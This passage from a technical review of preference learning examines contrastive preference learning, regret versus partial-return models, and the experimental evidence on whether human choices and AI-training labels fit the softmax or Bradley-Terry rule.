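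With limited data, very different policies can have the same loss. Suppose a state has three actions, and people have compared only the first two, preferring each half the time. A policy with probabilities of 50%, 50% and 0% has the same loss as one with 10%, 10% and 80%, although the second mostly takes an action that nobody has judged. To address this, CPL multiplies the rejected segment's log-probabilities by a number λ below 1, usually 0.5, so that making all the recorded actions more likely lowers the loss.

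This helps in practice, but the modified formula is no longer a model of choice. If two segments each have a total log-probability of −20, the formula with α = 0.1 gives each a 27% chance of being preferred, and these chances add up to 54% instead of 100%.

### Two kinds of advantage

The identity A* = α log π* holds only when the values include entropy bonuses. Knox and colleagues used ordinary advantages, which lack these bonuses, in their human study. Hejna and colleagues cite that study as support for their choice model, but the A* in their model includes the bonuses.

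The ordinary and entropy-regularised advantages differ when several actions are tied for best. The ordinary advantage of each is zero. In the entropy-regularised version, the values of exp(A*/α) in a state are probabilities and must sum to one. If k actions are tied for best and the rest are so much worse that their probability is negligible, each of the k actions has a probability of about 1/k and an advantage of about −α ln k. The advantage is negative because the state's value includes a bonus for choosing at random among the k actions, and the value of any single action doesn't include that bonus.

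Suppose a robot makes no mistakes in two four-step segments. In one it crosses a narrow beam, where only one action at each step is any good, and in the other it crosses an open floor, where ten actions at each step are equally good. Ordinary regret is zero for both, so a model based on it predicts that people choose each segment 50% of the time. CPL's score is 0 for the beam and −4α ln 10 for the floor, so CPL predicts that people choose the beam with probability σ(4α ln 10), which is 72% at α = 0.1 and 52% at α = 0.01.

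An observer seems to have little reason to rate the robot lower because it had other good options. If people do split evenly, training will try to make the two segments equally probable under the policy. It can do this by favouring the floor actions that happen to appear in the data, which reduces variety, or by making the correct step on the beam less likely, which leads to more falls. Comparisons between good and bad steps on the beam would counteract the second effect.

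A small α nearly removes the discrepancy but, like a small β in DPO, makes the policy nearly deterministic. For the model to predict a 73% preference, the total log-probabilities of the two segments must differ by 1/α, which is 10 at α = 0.1 and 100 at α = 0.01. A gap of 100 spread evenly over four steps makes each preferred action about 70 billion times as probable as its counterpart.

Longer segments spread the gap over more steps. With 64 steps and α = 0.1, each preferred action only needs to be 17% more probable than its counterpart. But the entropy terms also add up over the segment. If the beam and the floor each lasted 64 steps, CPL would predict odds of 2.5 million to one in favour of the beam.

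Two modelling choices can shrink this problem. The first is to use a reference policy that already spreads its probability over the sensible actions. CPL's score then becomes α log(π*/π_ref), which is zero on both the beam and the floor if the reference policy is already optimal there. The second is to use a policy with a fixed amount of randomness. In their main robot experiments, Hejna and colleagues used a bell curve of constant width around a preferred action and computed log π as minus the squared distance from that action, so the preferred action scores zero in every state, as it would under ordinary advantage. If several actions are good, though, the policy can centre on only one of them, and the others score below zero.

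A later method, Dual-Feedback Actor, trains on the same kind of log-probability loss for single actions. In *Fusing Rewards and Preferences in Reinforcement Learning*, Khorasani, Salehkaleybar and colleagues (2025) explicitly assume that choices follow the Bradley-Terry model applied to the entropy-regularised Q*. They need this assumption to prove that the loss recovers the soft-optimal policy, but the algorithm can run without it.

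### Tests with simulated labels

Hejna and colleagues first tested CPL on six simulated robot-arm tasks from the MetaWorld benchmark, such as opening a drawer and picking an object from a bin. They recorded behaviour from policies that succeeded 16% to 60% of the time and cut it into 64-step segments. A policy, rather than people, labelled the segments. They had trained this policy to 100% success with soft actor-critic (SAC), a reinforcement learning algorithm that uses the same entropy bonus as CPL.

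These labels did not exactly match CPL's formula either, because the researchers estimated a state's value as the average Q* of the expert's actions, without the entropy term. They also tried other ways of computing regret, including α log π. The methods should be equivalent in theory, but they gave different results in practice.

The main baseline was P-IQL, which fits a reward model to the comparisons and then applies an offline reinforcement learning algorithm. When the robot had direct access to the positions of objects, CPL outperformed the earlier methods on five of the six tasks with 10,000 comparisons among 20,000 segments. It did even better with 2,500 segments all compared with one another. When the robot had only camera images, CPL outperformed P-IQL on four tasks with the denser comparisons and performed about as well as P-IQL with the sparser ones. CPL also trained 1.6 times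 as fast as P-IQL and used less than a quarter as many parameters.

These results are weak evidence on whether regret is the right score, because assuming partial return does little harm to P-IQL's performance. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) examines what happens when people judge by regret but an algorithm assumes partial return. The algorithm then learns an estimate of the optimal advantage and treats it as reward. If the estimate is exact, the highest reward available in every state is zero, and only the actions that were optimal under the true reward earn it. The mistake therefore leaves the set of optimal policies unchanged. It can also speed up learning, because each action's immediate reward already reflects its long-term consequences.

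Using an inexact estimate of the advantage as a reward can do harm. Adding a constant to every step's reward does not change the predicted choices between segments of equal length, so the data cannot determine the constant. If it is too high, the robot can collect reward forever by looping, and if it is too low, the robot tries to end the task as soon as possible. Knox and colleagues ran 1,080 tests in small grid worlds, comparing policies that used the estimate as a reward with policies that took the action with the highest estimated advantage. The two performed differently in 75 tests, and the bias towards looping or ending early correctly predicted which would do better in 73 of them. CPL avoids the problem because a policy's probabilities must sum to one, which fixes the constant.

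The same reasoning applies to chatbots, which engineers have often trained as if each reply ended the conversation. That is hard to justify if the learned score is a reward. If the score is an advantage, it already accounts for what follows, so picking the highest-scoring reply is correct.

So CPL's lead over P-IQL probably comes from easier optimisation. The lead has not proved robust. In *Policy-labeled Preference Learning*, Cho, Ju and colleagues (2025) reran CPL on the original data and came close to the published success rates on every task except sliding a plate, where they got 45% with dense comparisons instead of the published 61%. They then built a new dataset by a similar procedure, but with somewhat noisier labels and without cutting the steps after the robot had succeeded, as Hejna and colleagues had done. On the sparse version of this dataset, P-IQL beat CPL on all six tasks.

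### Tests with human labels

Hejna and colleagues also used real human preferences about simulated walking and hopping robots from the D4RL benchmark. Each dataset had only 100 or 500 labels, so they trained a model to predict people's choices between segments, then used its predictions to label many more pairs for CPL. The table gives scores on D4RL's scale, where 100 is roughly expert performance. Preference Transformer is another method that learns a reward model first.

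| Dataset | Human labels | CPL | P-IQL | Preference Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper-Medium-Expert | 100 | 109.1 | 88.6 | 86.7 |
| Walker-Medium-Expert | 100 | 109.2 | 99.9 | 110.2 |
| Hopper-Medium-Replay | 500 | 72.4 | 60.2 | 78.9 |
| Walker-Medium-Replay | 500 | 48.3 | 71.6 | 76.6 |

CPL won clearly on Hopper-Medium-Expert and lost badly on Walker-Medium-Replay. Hejna and colleagues suggest that the Walker labels may not follow the regret model, because a single person produced them using rules planned in advance. This explanation is plausible, but they offered it after seeing the result and did not test it. Four datasets are also too few to separate the effect of the choice model from the algorithms' other differences, including the extra model that generated most of CPL's labels.

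### Does it matter who produced the behaviour?

Cho and colleagues argue that CPL has the wrong notion of regret for another reason. The optimal advantage of an action assumes that the robot will act optimally afterwards. If a clumsy policy produced the clip, that policy will probably make more mistakes, which CPL's score ignores. In their example, an optimal policy gets its best results from one state and a weaker policy gets its best results from another. An algorithm that isn't given the policy behind each clip receives contradictory evidence about the two states, and wrongly models the contradiction as randomness in the environment.

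Their method, policy-labeled preference learning (PPL), replaces Q* with the expected total under the policy that actually produced the behaviour, π_b. They prove that each step's score is then

α [log π*(a|s) − D(π_b ‖ π*)]

where D adds up the KL divergences between the two policies over the states that π_b is likely to visit next. In training, the new term draws the learned policy towards the policies behind preferred clips and away from those behind rejected ones. Without it, the method reduces to CPL.

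This is a doubtful account of human judgement. Someone watching a short clip usually does not know what the robot would have done next. Summing the score over a clip also counts an expected future mistake once for each step that leads up to it.

On the new dataset, with sparse comparisons, PPL had a higher average success rate over the six tasks than CPL or P-IQL. It averaged 72% when a single policy had produced all the behaviour and 66% when the data also included a much weaker policy. CPL's average fell from 51% to 40%, and P-IQL's from 69% to 58%. Because both fell by about 11 points, CPL's treatment of all behaviour as optimal is unlikely to explain its drop. On the original CPL data, PPL and CPL performed about equally.

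An ablation gives better evidence that it helps to know which policy produced each clip. Cho and colleagues withheld the true policies and had PPL assume that each clip came from a policy that always takes the recorded actions. Performance dropped slightly when one policy had produced all the data and much more when the data came from a mix of policies.

### When the soft-optimal policy prefers the wrong action

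CPL is guaranteed to recover the soft-optimal policy, but that policy may be a poor one. *When Maximum Entropy Misleads Policy Optimization* (Zhang, Chang and Gao, 2025) shows this with a two-step task in which actions are numbers between −1 and 1. At the first step, a negative number leads to a good state and a positive number to a bad one. In the good state, an action between −0.1 and 0.1 earns 1 point and any other action loses 20. In the bad state, every action loses 1 point.

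An ordinary optimal policy goes to the good state and earns the point. But at α = 1, the entropy bonus is larger in the bad state, where the policy can act completely at random without making things worse. With the bonus included, going to the good state is worth −0.603 and going to the bad state −0.304, so the soft-optimal policy picks the bad state 57% of the time. SAC, restricted to a bell-shaped policy, picked it almost every time.

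With these rewards, the soft-optimal policy makes the wrong choice only if α is above about 0.87, so it would choose correctly at the 0.1 that CPL used on MetaWorld. But the effect of α depends on the size of the rewards, and dividing them all by ten would bring the error back at 0.1. Zhang and colleagues also prove that adding states to a task can make its soft-optimal policy perform as badly as the worst policy for the original task, without affecting the truly optimal policy. The proof doesn't show how common such tasks are.

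Their experiments suggest that the problem arises in realistic control tasks. SAC did worse than PPO, a standard algorithm that they ran without an entropy bonus, at steering a fast vehicle, flying a quadrotor and controlling a four-legged robot, all of which need precise actions at critical moments. SAC improved on the vehicle and the quadrotor when they modified it to ignore the bonus wherever it substantially changed the values of actions. On three other tasks, including one where the robot must find a way round a wall, ordinary SAC beat PPO because the bonus made it explore more.

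CPL would learn the wrong preference in the two-step task if its labels came from entropy-regularised regret. It could do better with labels from people who judge by ordinary regret. They would see the move to the bad state as 1.98 points worse (2 points, slightly discounted for the delay). If they compared single first moves, CPL at α = 1 would learn odds of 7 to 1 in favour of the good state. In this case the mismatch between the human score and CPL's formula improves the policy, although CPL no longer recovers the soft-optimal policy guaranteed by its theorem.

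## Do people choose as the softmax rule predicts?

Psychologists and economists have tested the softmax rule for more than half a century, mostly with gambles, snacks and household goods, and have found several ways people depart from it. Some of these departures matter little for preference learning, because training data usually comes from choices between two options and the best-known departures occur only with three or more.

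### When a third option appears

Gérard Debreu objected that independence from irrelevant alternatives (IIA) mishandles near-duplicates, and the textbook version of his objection uses buses. Suppose half of a town's commuters drive and half take a red bus, and the bus company then adds blue buses that are identical except for their color. The softmax rule predicts that the share who drive will fall from 50% to 33%. It is far more likely that half will keep driving and the rest will split between the red and blue buses.

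Economists often deal with this using a model called nested logit, which groups similar options. *Categorize and randomize* (2024) notes that the model assumes the random errors within a group are correlated, so someone who dislikes the red bus on a given day dislikes the blue one too. When two options share most of their random error, the shared part cancels in the comparison. For the same gap in score, people should therefore pick the better of two similar options more reliably than the better of two dissimilar ones, whereas a softmax rule with a single temperature for all pairs predicts equal reliability.

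Amos Tversky found the bus pattern, which psychologists call the similarity effect, in experiments in the 1970s. In the compromise effect, an option gains on another because a new option makes it the middle choice. *Deviations of rational choice* describes an experiment in which people chose between a cheap camera and a mid-range one, and picked each about half the time. A second group could also choose an expensive camera. About half of them took the mid-range camera and about a quarter took each of the others. The odds of choosing mid-range over cheap rose from even to 2 to 1, but under the softmax rule they should not change.

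The attraction effect involves a decoy that is worse than one option in every respect but better than the other in at least one. For example, suppose apartment A scores 7.4 for size and 5.7 for location, and apartment B scores 5.9 and 7.2. A decoy that scores 6.3 and 5.0 is worse than A on both counts, but it is larger than B. Almost nobody wants the decoy, but adding it makes people more likely to choose A.

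Besides violating IIA, this can also violate regularity, the principle that adding an option never makes an existing one more popular. *The attraction effect in perceptual decision-making* recounts that Duncan Luce once considered regularity the only axiom of rational choice that no data had contradicted, until Huber, Payne and Puto demonstrated the attraction effect in 1982. Regularity holds in any model where people add random noise to fixed scores and choose the option with the highest total, whatever the noise distribution. It also holds for any mixture of such people with different tastes, so neither a different noise distribution nor disagreement between people can explain a violation.

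### How large and how reliable are these effects?

Hasan, Liu and colleagues (2025) ran the largest recent test of the attraction effect, reported in *A registered report on presentation factors that influence the attraction effect*. They recruited 2,293 people online, most of whom made 12 choices between three versions of a product such as a laptop or a pack of paper towels. The researchers varied the order of the options, the layout, and whether people saw numbers or bar charts, which gave 24 conditions, and the effect was statistically significant in 23 of them. On average, people chose the option that the decoy favoured (the target) 1.5 times as often as its competitor.

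Under the softmax rule, odds of 1.5 to 1 correspond to a score gap of 0.4 times the temperature, so the decoy has the same effect as a modest improvement in the target. The choices also clearly violate regularity. People picked the decoy in about 6% of trials and the target in about 57%, but regularity would limit the target's average share to 50% because each product could have a decoy on either side.

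Other researchers have often failed to find the attraction effect. Yang and Lynn made 91 attempts to produce it and got only 11 reliable effects (*More Evidence Challenging the Robustness and Usefulness of the Attraction Effect*, 2014). Pictures and meaningful verbal descriptions weakened it substantially. Hasan and colleagues describe experiments by Frederick and colleagues in which a mouldy apple did not make people more likely to choose a fresh apple over an orange.

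These results are compatible if the effect depends on how easily people notice that the target beats the decoy. In Hasan and colleagues' experiment, the effect was strongest when people saw the decoy first and the target next to it, and weakest when the competitor was between them. The effect was also stronger with numbers than with charts. One long written answer is seldom so clearly better than another, so a poor third answer would probably have less influence than a poor third row in a table of numbers.

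Some of the evidence on compromise and similarity comes from a faulty measure. Researchers often show the same two core options with a third that should favour one of them, then with a third that should favour the other, and pool the counts. Suppose someone picks the favoured option 30 times out of 50 in one set and 10 times out of 25 in the other. The pooled share is 53%, which looks like a small context effect, but the separate shares of 60% and 40% average 50%, which indicates no effect. In *A robust Bayesian test for identifying context effects in multiattribute decision-making*, Katsimpokis, Fontanesi and Rieskamp (2022) reanalysed five studies with a measure that avoids this bias. They found the attraction effect in four, the compromise effect in two and the similarity effect in one.

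Several psychological models can produce all three effects. Hasan and colleagues describe one in which people accumulate evidence by comparing options in pairs, giving more weight to pairs of similar options. The target then benefits because it easily beats the decoy. But such models predict how the effect depends on layout or order only with further assumptions about attention. The behaviour may also be partly sensible. *Probabilistic functionalism as a limiting condition for robustness* reports that the attraction effect grows with the probability that the decoy's position indicates the better option.

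These effects require at least three options, so they are not evidence against the Bradley-Terry model for isolated pairs. They matter when people choose from or rank a longer list and an engineer then splits the result into pairs, because the other items on the list may have influenced each implied comparison. *Measuring IIA Violations in Similarity Choices with Bayesian Models* (2025) warns against a similar practice. In its online surveys, people judged which item was most similar to a given item. IIA violations were common even when the researchers generated the questions at random, and further experiments ruled out differences between people as the cause.

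### Do people have a consistent ordering?

Choices between pairs fit the softmax rule only if the log-odds of picking A over C equal the log-odds of A over B plus those of B over C. If a person picks A over B 90% of the time, and B over C 90% of the time, the rule requires 98.8% for A over C. Strong stochastic transitivity requires at least 90%, the higher of the other two rates. Weak stochastic transitivity requires only at least 50%, because it only rules out cycles in what the person usually picks.

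In 1969 Tversky published an experiment that seemed to show people violating even the weak version. Students compared five gambles, each with a slightly smaller prize and a slightly better chance of winning than the last. When comparing neighbouring gambles, a person might ignore the small difference in probability and take the larger prize, but prefer the safer gamble when comparing the two extremes. That would produce a cycle. Tversky screened 18 volunteers, kept the eight who seemed most prone to cycles, and had each of them compare all ten pairs 20 times.

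Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011), in *Transitivity of Preferences*, argue that neither this experiment nor more than 20 later studies provide unambiguous evidence that individuals have intransitive preferences. One of their objections is that only one of Tversky's violations was significant under the correct statistical test. Iverson and Falmagne had shown this in 1985, but few of the hundreds of papers citing Tversky mentioned it.

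Their other objection is that a person can have a consistent ordering at every moment and still make choices that form a cycle overall. They imagine a professor who always meets a student at whichever of two places is closer to that day's classroom. She teaches near the alumni centre on Mondays, the library on Wednesdays and the coffee shop on Fridays. Given the distances, she picks the alumni centre over the library, the library over the coffee shop, and the coffee shop over the alumni centre, each two-thirds of the time. These choices form a cycle even though she always picks the shorter walk.

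They therefore test whether choices could come from any mixture of consistent orderings. For every three options, such a mixture requires

P(A over B) + P(B over C) − P(A over C) ≤ 1

Under the mixture model, A must beat C at least 80% of the time in the example with two 90% preferences. One of Tversky's eight students violated the model significantly. So did four of 107 data sets that pooled choices from many people, about as many as chance would produce. Regenwetter and colleagues also ran a new experiment with 18 unscreened students and three sets of gambles. Only one student violated the model significantly, in two of the sets. In simulations, the test correctly rejected about 77% of alternatives chosen at random, so it was able to detect violations.

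This is a good defence of consistent preferences, but it gives the softmax rule little support. A softmax chooser is one special case of the mixture model, and the professor is another. No set of scores and no temperature can make a softmax chooser produce the professor's cycle. The mixture model also allows any rate from 80% to 100%, where the softmax rule requires 98.8%.

### Cycles that noise does not explain

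Economists in Zurich have since used response times to look for cycles that neither noise nor changing preferences could produce. The method of Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Garagnani (2023), in *Identifying Nontransitive Preferences*, relies on the well-established finding that people decide faster when they feel more strongly. Suppose a person faces the same pair many times, and count the picks made within one second, within two seconds, and so on. If A is ahead of B at every cut-off, strong momentary preferences for A are at least as common as equally strong ones for B. Writing D for the momentary strength of preference for A, its average is

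E[D] = ∫ [P(D > s) − P(D < −s)] ds, for s from 0 to infinity

No term in the integral is negative, so the average preference must favour A or be neutral. This holds for any noise distribution with a mean of zero.

The professor would fail this test. If she scores the three places 2, 1 and 0 by how close they are that day, the alumni centre beats the library by one point on two days and loses by two points on the third, so the average difference is zero. She would pick the library less often but faster, so the library would be ahead at the early cut-offs. More generally, if every option has an average score, the average differences around a cycle must add up to zero, so they cannot all favour the next option in the cycle.

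The Zurich team applied the method to two existing experiments on gambles, with 60 and 30 participants. The method could identify every preference around a cycle of options in 21% of cases in one experiment and 54% in the other. Of those cases, 19% and 14% respectively were intransitive. In the most common pattern, which resembled Tversky's explanation, people accepted a series of small cuts in the prize for small gains in the probability of winning, then made one large trade in the opposite direction.

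But the theorem is about a person's true choice rates and response times, which the team had to estimate from 48 choices per pair in one experiment and 20 in the other. Someone who tossed a coin for every choice would produce a majority cycle in about a quarter of triples. Some of the revealed cycles may therefore come from sampling error, so the results fall short of showing that no model of noise can explain them. Gambles like these, with two attributes that trade off in small steps, are also designed to produce cycles. The results still give reason to doubt that everyone's choices between gambles follow a single scale.

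### Disagreement between people

Strong stochastic transitivity often fails in data pooled from many people. Si (2026), in *Is Complexity the Problem?*, reanalysed an experiment in which 31 people each chose once between every pair of 17 snacks. Of the 680 triples of snacks, 41.8% violated strong stochastic transitivity. Si also examined an experiment in which 40 people per comparison judged which of two distorted pictures looked more like the original. About 30% of the image triples violated it. The original researchers had modelled the image data with the logistic formula, giving each picture a single similarity score.

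These raw percentages overstate the problem, because a choice rate estimated from 31 people has a standard error of up to 9 percentage points. But some violations are large. In the snack experiment, 84% chose KitKat over M&M's and 58% chose M&M's over Fruit Snacks. Under the softmax rule, 88% should have chosen KitKat over Fruit Snacks, but only 61% did. A Bradley-Terry model fitted to these three observed rates (84%, 58% and 61%) predicts 74%, 48% and 72% respectively, so it misses each by about ten points. It also ranks Fruit Snacks above M&M's, although most people who compared the two chose M&M's.

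One explanation is that KitKat and Fruit Snacks are hard to compare. Another is that about half the participants like chocolate and the rest prefer fruit. Si worked out which sets of choice rates could come from a mixture of people who each satisfy strong stochastic transitivity but have different tastes. Such a mixture could account for every snack triple and 99.9% of the image triples. Even in its most flexible form, a model with a single set of scores and varying difficulty could not account for 4% of the snack triples and 0.9% of the image triples.

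The snack experiment also tested directly whether participants' tastes differed. Participants said ten times whether they preferred each snack to a 3 Musketeers bar. For Fruit Snacks and M&M's, 26 of the 31 gave the same answer all ten times to both questions. Nine of them always ranked Fruit Snacks above the bar and M&M's below it, and six always did the opposite. So most of the apparent randomness in the choice between these two snacks is probably disagreement between participants, and asking each person again would not average it away.

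Si's result shows that a violation of the softmax rule in pooled data is poor evidence about how any individual chooses. Difficulty may still matter, since a mixture of tastes can fit many patterns of choice and both causes could operate at once.

### Does the noise depend only on the score gap?

People make fewer errors when the gap between the options is larger, as the softmax rule predicts. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues call this one of the most robust facts in psychology, and it holds for matters of taste, such as favourite colours, as well as for judgements with a correct answer. But whether the same gap produces the same error rate everywhere is in doubt.

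*Capturing the Complexity of Human Strategic Decision-Making with Machine Learning* (Zhu, Peterson and colleagues, 2024) tested this on an unusually large scale. The researchers generated 2,416 simple games in which two players each choose between two moves, and the combination determines what both earn. More than 4,600 people made 93,460 choices, with no feedback between games. The researchers measured how well different models predicted the share of people choosing each move, on a scale where 0% is chance and 100% is the performance of a neural network trained directly on the choices.

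Nash equilibrium, the standard theory of perfectly rational play, scored 24%. A softmax model with a single temperature, in which players dislike risk and expect their opponent to move at random, scored 82%. Another softmax model, in which players think one step further ahead, scored 96% when both the players' own noise and their beliefs about the opponent's noise could vary from game to game. Variation in the players' own noise mattered more than variation in their beliefs.

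A fixed temperature therefore accounts for much of how people choose, and a varying one closes most of the remaining gap. The noisier games tended to require more steps of reasoning or more awkward trade-offs between payoffs. In a second experiment with 500 new games, people took longer and felt less certain of their choices in games that scored higher on the researchers' complexity index, though the correlations were modest, at 0.23 and 0.24. Zhu and colleagues fitted the models to choices pooled across about 39 people per game, so some of the apparent noise in the complex games may again be disagreement between people, in this case about what the opponent will do.

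Time pressure can also change the temperature. Psychologists often model a quick decision as a running total of noisy evidence, which drifts towards the better option until it reaches a threshold on one side or the other. If the drift is k times the score gap, the thresholds are at +h and −h, and the noise has variance s² per second, the probability of picking a over b is

P(a over b) = 1 / (1 + exp(−2hk[r(a) − r(b)]/s²))

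This is exactly the Bradley-Terry model, with a temperature of s²/(2hk). Someone in a hurry sets a lower threshold. If a person picks the better option 73% of the time, halving the threshold cuts their average decision time to about a quarter. It also doubles the temperature, so they pick the better option only 62% of the time. The simplest form of evidence accumulation therefore supports the logistic curve, but gives a reason to expect different temperatures for careful and hurried labellers.

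Probability matching is a different kind of departure. In the classic experiment, one of two lights comes on at random on each trial, and people try to predict which it will be. If the left light comes on in 70% of trials, someone who always guesses left will be right 70% of the time. Many people instead guess left on about 70% of trials, which makes them right only about 58% of the time. Practice, feedback and payment reduce this habit.

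Whether probability matching fits the softmax rule depends on the score. If the score is the logarithm of each light's probability, a softmax chooser with a temperature of 1 matches exactly. If the score is the expected number of correct guesses, matching requires a temperature of 0.47 when the left light comes on 70% of the time and 0.36 when it comes on 90% of the time, so no single temperature works. A labeller who is 70% sure that one answer is better could similarly pick it 70% of the time. Those picks would reflect the labeller's confidence, which can be high even when the difference in quality is small.

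### Which departures matter for pairwise labels?

The table compares four models of noise by the percentage of people who pick the worse of two options. All four agree when the gap is one point. One model adds a constant lapse rate, so 4% of picks are random guesses. In the last column, half the comparisons have four times the temperature of the other half.

| Gap in score | Softmax | Normal noise (probit) | Softmax with lapses | Softmax with mixed difficulty |
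|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26.9% | 26.9% | 26.9% | 26.9% |
| 2 | 11.9% | 10.9% | 12.5% | 16.1% |
| 3 | 4.7% | 3.2% | 5.9% | 10.8% |
| 5 | 0.7% | 0.1% | 2.5% | 5.0% |

Softmax and probit differ little until the gap between the options' scores is large, and by then even a few careless picks matter more than the choice of rule. Hasan and colleagues' online participants chose a plainly inferior decoy in about 6% of trials, and participants in *Gaze-dependent evidence accumulation predicts multi-alternative risky choice behaviour* did so in about 2%. Carelessness is the natural explanation, but a softmax chooser would also pick a decoy 6% of the time if its score were below the target's by a little over twice the temperature.

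Mixed difficulty has a larger effect. An algorithm that assumed a single temperature would infer a gap of about three points from a 5% error rate when the true gap is five. It would also overweight picks on hard questions and underweight picks on easy ones. Zhu and colleagues' results indicate that this variation is likely wherever labellers judge both simple and complicated material.

Disagreement between labellers is at least as serious, because no adjustment to the temperature can fix it. A model that learns a separate noise level for each kind of question still has only one score for KitKat. A single scale may also fail for other reasons. Lee and Chen (2026), in *Pairwise Comparisons without Stochastic Transitivity*, predict better than the Bradley-Terry model by dropping the assumption of an overall ranking, especially for games that involve several skills or strategies. But in those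 games a cycle can come from the contest itself, as in rock-paper-scissors, so their result is weaker evidence about human preferences than the snack and image experiments.

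## Do the labels used to train AI fit the assumed model?

The labels used to train AI systems are harder to test against the assumed model than choices between gambles or snacks. Nobody knows the true scores of two chatbot answers, and labellers seldom see the same pair twice, so researchers cannot easily check how often people pick the better answer for a given difference in score. When people label behaviour instead of chatbot answers, researchers have avoided the first problem by inventing a game and teaching people its rewards.

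### Labels on behaviour

In the human study that supports the regret model, Knox and colleagues had people judge how a delivery van drove around a ten-by-ten grid. Reaching the destination earned 50 points, hitting a sheep lost 50, and either one ended the run. Every move lost 1 point, or 2 on brick, with small adjustments for coins and roadblocks. The online participants learned these rewards as dollar amounts and practised driving the van, then each compared 40 to 50 pairs of short clips. They could pick a clip, answer "same", or say that they couldn't tell. The researchers discarded the "couldn't tell" answers and removed people who had misunderstood the task, including anyone who preferred hitting a sheep. That left 1,812 preferences from 50 people.

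They compared partial return and regret by cross-entropy, the average negative logarithm of the probability a model gave to the recorded answer. Lower is better. Guessing 50% every time gives 0.69, partial return got 0.62 and regret got 0.57. These scores correspond to geometric mean probabilities of 50%, 54% and 57% for the recorded answer.

This is good evidence that people consider where a clip starts and ends as well as the rewards along the way. A separate test that did not rely on the softmax rule supported this. Among pairs of clips with the same difference in partial return, people tended to prefer the clip that had improved the van's prospects more, with rank correlations of at least 0.3.

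The losses are much weaker evidence about the softmax rule, because both models use it. The researchers also fitted a multiplier for the rewards before computing each loss, which amounts to choosing the best temperature for each model. A cruder rule that picked a favourite in every pair and always gave it a 74% chance would also get a loss of 0.57 if its picks were right 74% of the time. So a loss of 0.57 doesn't show that people made fewer mistakes when the gap was larger, let alone that their errors followed a logistic curve.

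The small improvement over guessing doesn't count against the softmax rule either. If the gap in every pair were equal to the temperature, a perfect softmax chooser would pick the better clip 73% of the time, and no model could predict those picks with an expected loss below 0.58. Answers of "same" raise this minimum further. The models give no probability to a tie, and the loss treats a tie as half a vote for each clip, so each tie has a loss of at least 0.69. The researchers would have needed people to judge the same pairs again to find out how close 0.57 is to the best achievable loss.

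### Can researchers make people fit the model?

Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tried to change the labels instead of the formula. They tested three interventions in the same kind of delivery game. The first displayed each clip's partial return or regret beside it, without telling people to use the score. The second taught people to calculate the score and gave them feedback as they practised. The third and lightest changed only the question. The control group read "Which path do you prefer?", while other groups read "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" (for partial return) or "Which path reflects better decision-making?" (for regret).

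The table shows whether people's picks fitted the target score better than the control group's picks did.

| Intervention | Target score | People (intervention / control) | Closer to the target? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Display the score | Partial return | 39 / 42 | Yes (p < 0.01) |
| Display the score | Regret | 43 / 42 | Yes (p < 0.01) |
| Train people | Partial return | 10 / 10 | Yes (p < 0.01) |
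| Train people | Regret | 10 / 10 | Yes (p < 0.01) |
| Train people, then switch to a new game | Partial return | 10 / 10 | Yes (p < 0.01) |
| Train people, then switch to a new game | Regret | 10 / 10 | No |
| Reword the question | Partial return | 9 / 9 | Yes, slightly (p < 0.05) |
| Reword the question | Regret | 9 / 9 | Slightly, not significant |
| Reword the question, in a game with chance | Regret | 10 / 10 | Slightly, not significant |
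| Reword the question, in a game with chance | Change in expected return | 10 / 10 | Slightly, not significant |

The last score, change in expected return, matters only when outcomes depend on luck. In that version of the game, tunnels sent the van to a random exit. Unlike regret, change in expected return depends on whether the exit was a lucky one. The question "Which path do you prefer to start with?" was meant to favour this score, but it moved people significantly towards regret. Small changes in wording therefore affect labels, though not always in the direction the designer intends.

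The transfer test used a new game with different rewards, in which a spaceship tries to reach Earth. Training in partial return carried over to this game, but training in regret did not. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect fatigue, because regret takes more effort to calculate and the people trained in it reported more trouble concentrating and following the method. Regret training also had less room to improve the fit, since even untrained people's choices fitted regret better than trained people's choices fitted partial return. Ten people per group are too few to tell which explanation matters more.

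The significant results also warrant caution because the groups were small. The tests compared individual picks, up to 50 from each person, and one person's picks tend to resemble each other. The p-values therefore make it seem more certain than it is that other people would respond the same way.

The researchers argue that these interventions left people's underlying rewards alone and changed only how people turned those rewards into choices. That is plausible in this game, where everyone had learned the same rewards beforehand. If an algorithm assumes that people answer a question about partial return, asking them that question removes a real mismatch.

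But the resulting picks no longer express what people would want the robot to do. In the earlier example of the two cars, someone who judges by partial return should pick the one that is about to hit the wall. An algorithm that assumes partial return can use that pick correctly, as long as other clips show how much a crash lowers the return. CPL would treat the same pick as evidence that driving at the wall was the better decision. Anyone who reuses these labels therefore needs to know which question people were answering.

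Labels that fit the assumed model better don't always produce better behaviour. People trained in partial return fitted that model better than the control group did, but the rewards learned from their picks produced worse behaviour. The researchers think this happened because picks based on partial return leave a constant in every step's reward undetermined, as described earlier.

For single chatbot answers, partial return and regret coincide, so these interventions would have little to correct until training uses longer conversations. A different problem is that people often disagree when they label answers.

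### When labellers disagree about an answer

Public datasets usually give only the majority's preference for each pair of answers. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) obtained every annotator's label for two datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2. In MultiPref, four people compared each of 10,000 pairs. In HelpSteer2, which has 12,000 pairs, three to five people scored each answer from 1 to 5, and the researchers took the difference between the two scores as the preference. Annotators disagreed about which answer was better in 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs, not counting pairs where everyone reported a tie or only a slight preference. In 11% of MultiPref pairs and 15% of HelpSteer2 pairs, each answer had at least one annotator who thought it was significantly better.

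The researchers then read samples of the disputed pairs and listed ten possible causes, several of which could apply to one pair. They identified length most often, in 38% of the MultiPref sample and 44% of the HelpSteer2 sample. Formatting contributed to 20% and 32%, and underspecified prompts, which allow more than one reasonable interpretation, to 20% and 22%. Mistakes in the answers contributed to 14% and 24%. Zhang and colleagues conclude that factors such as complexity, verbosity and underspecified prompts influence more than 75% of disagreements, and that most disagreements reflect individual preferences rather than annotation errors.

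The samples show that disputed answers usually differ in ways that are matters of taste. They are weaker evidence that stable tastes caused the disputes, because the researchers inferred the causes from the text and did not ask the annotators again. Someone who prefers the longer answer one day and the shorter one the next can produce the same labels as two people with fixed, opposite tastes.

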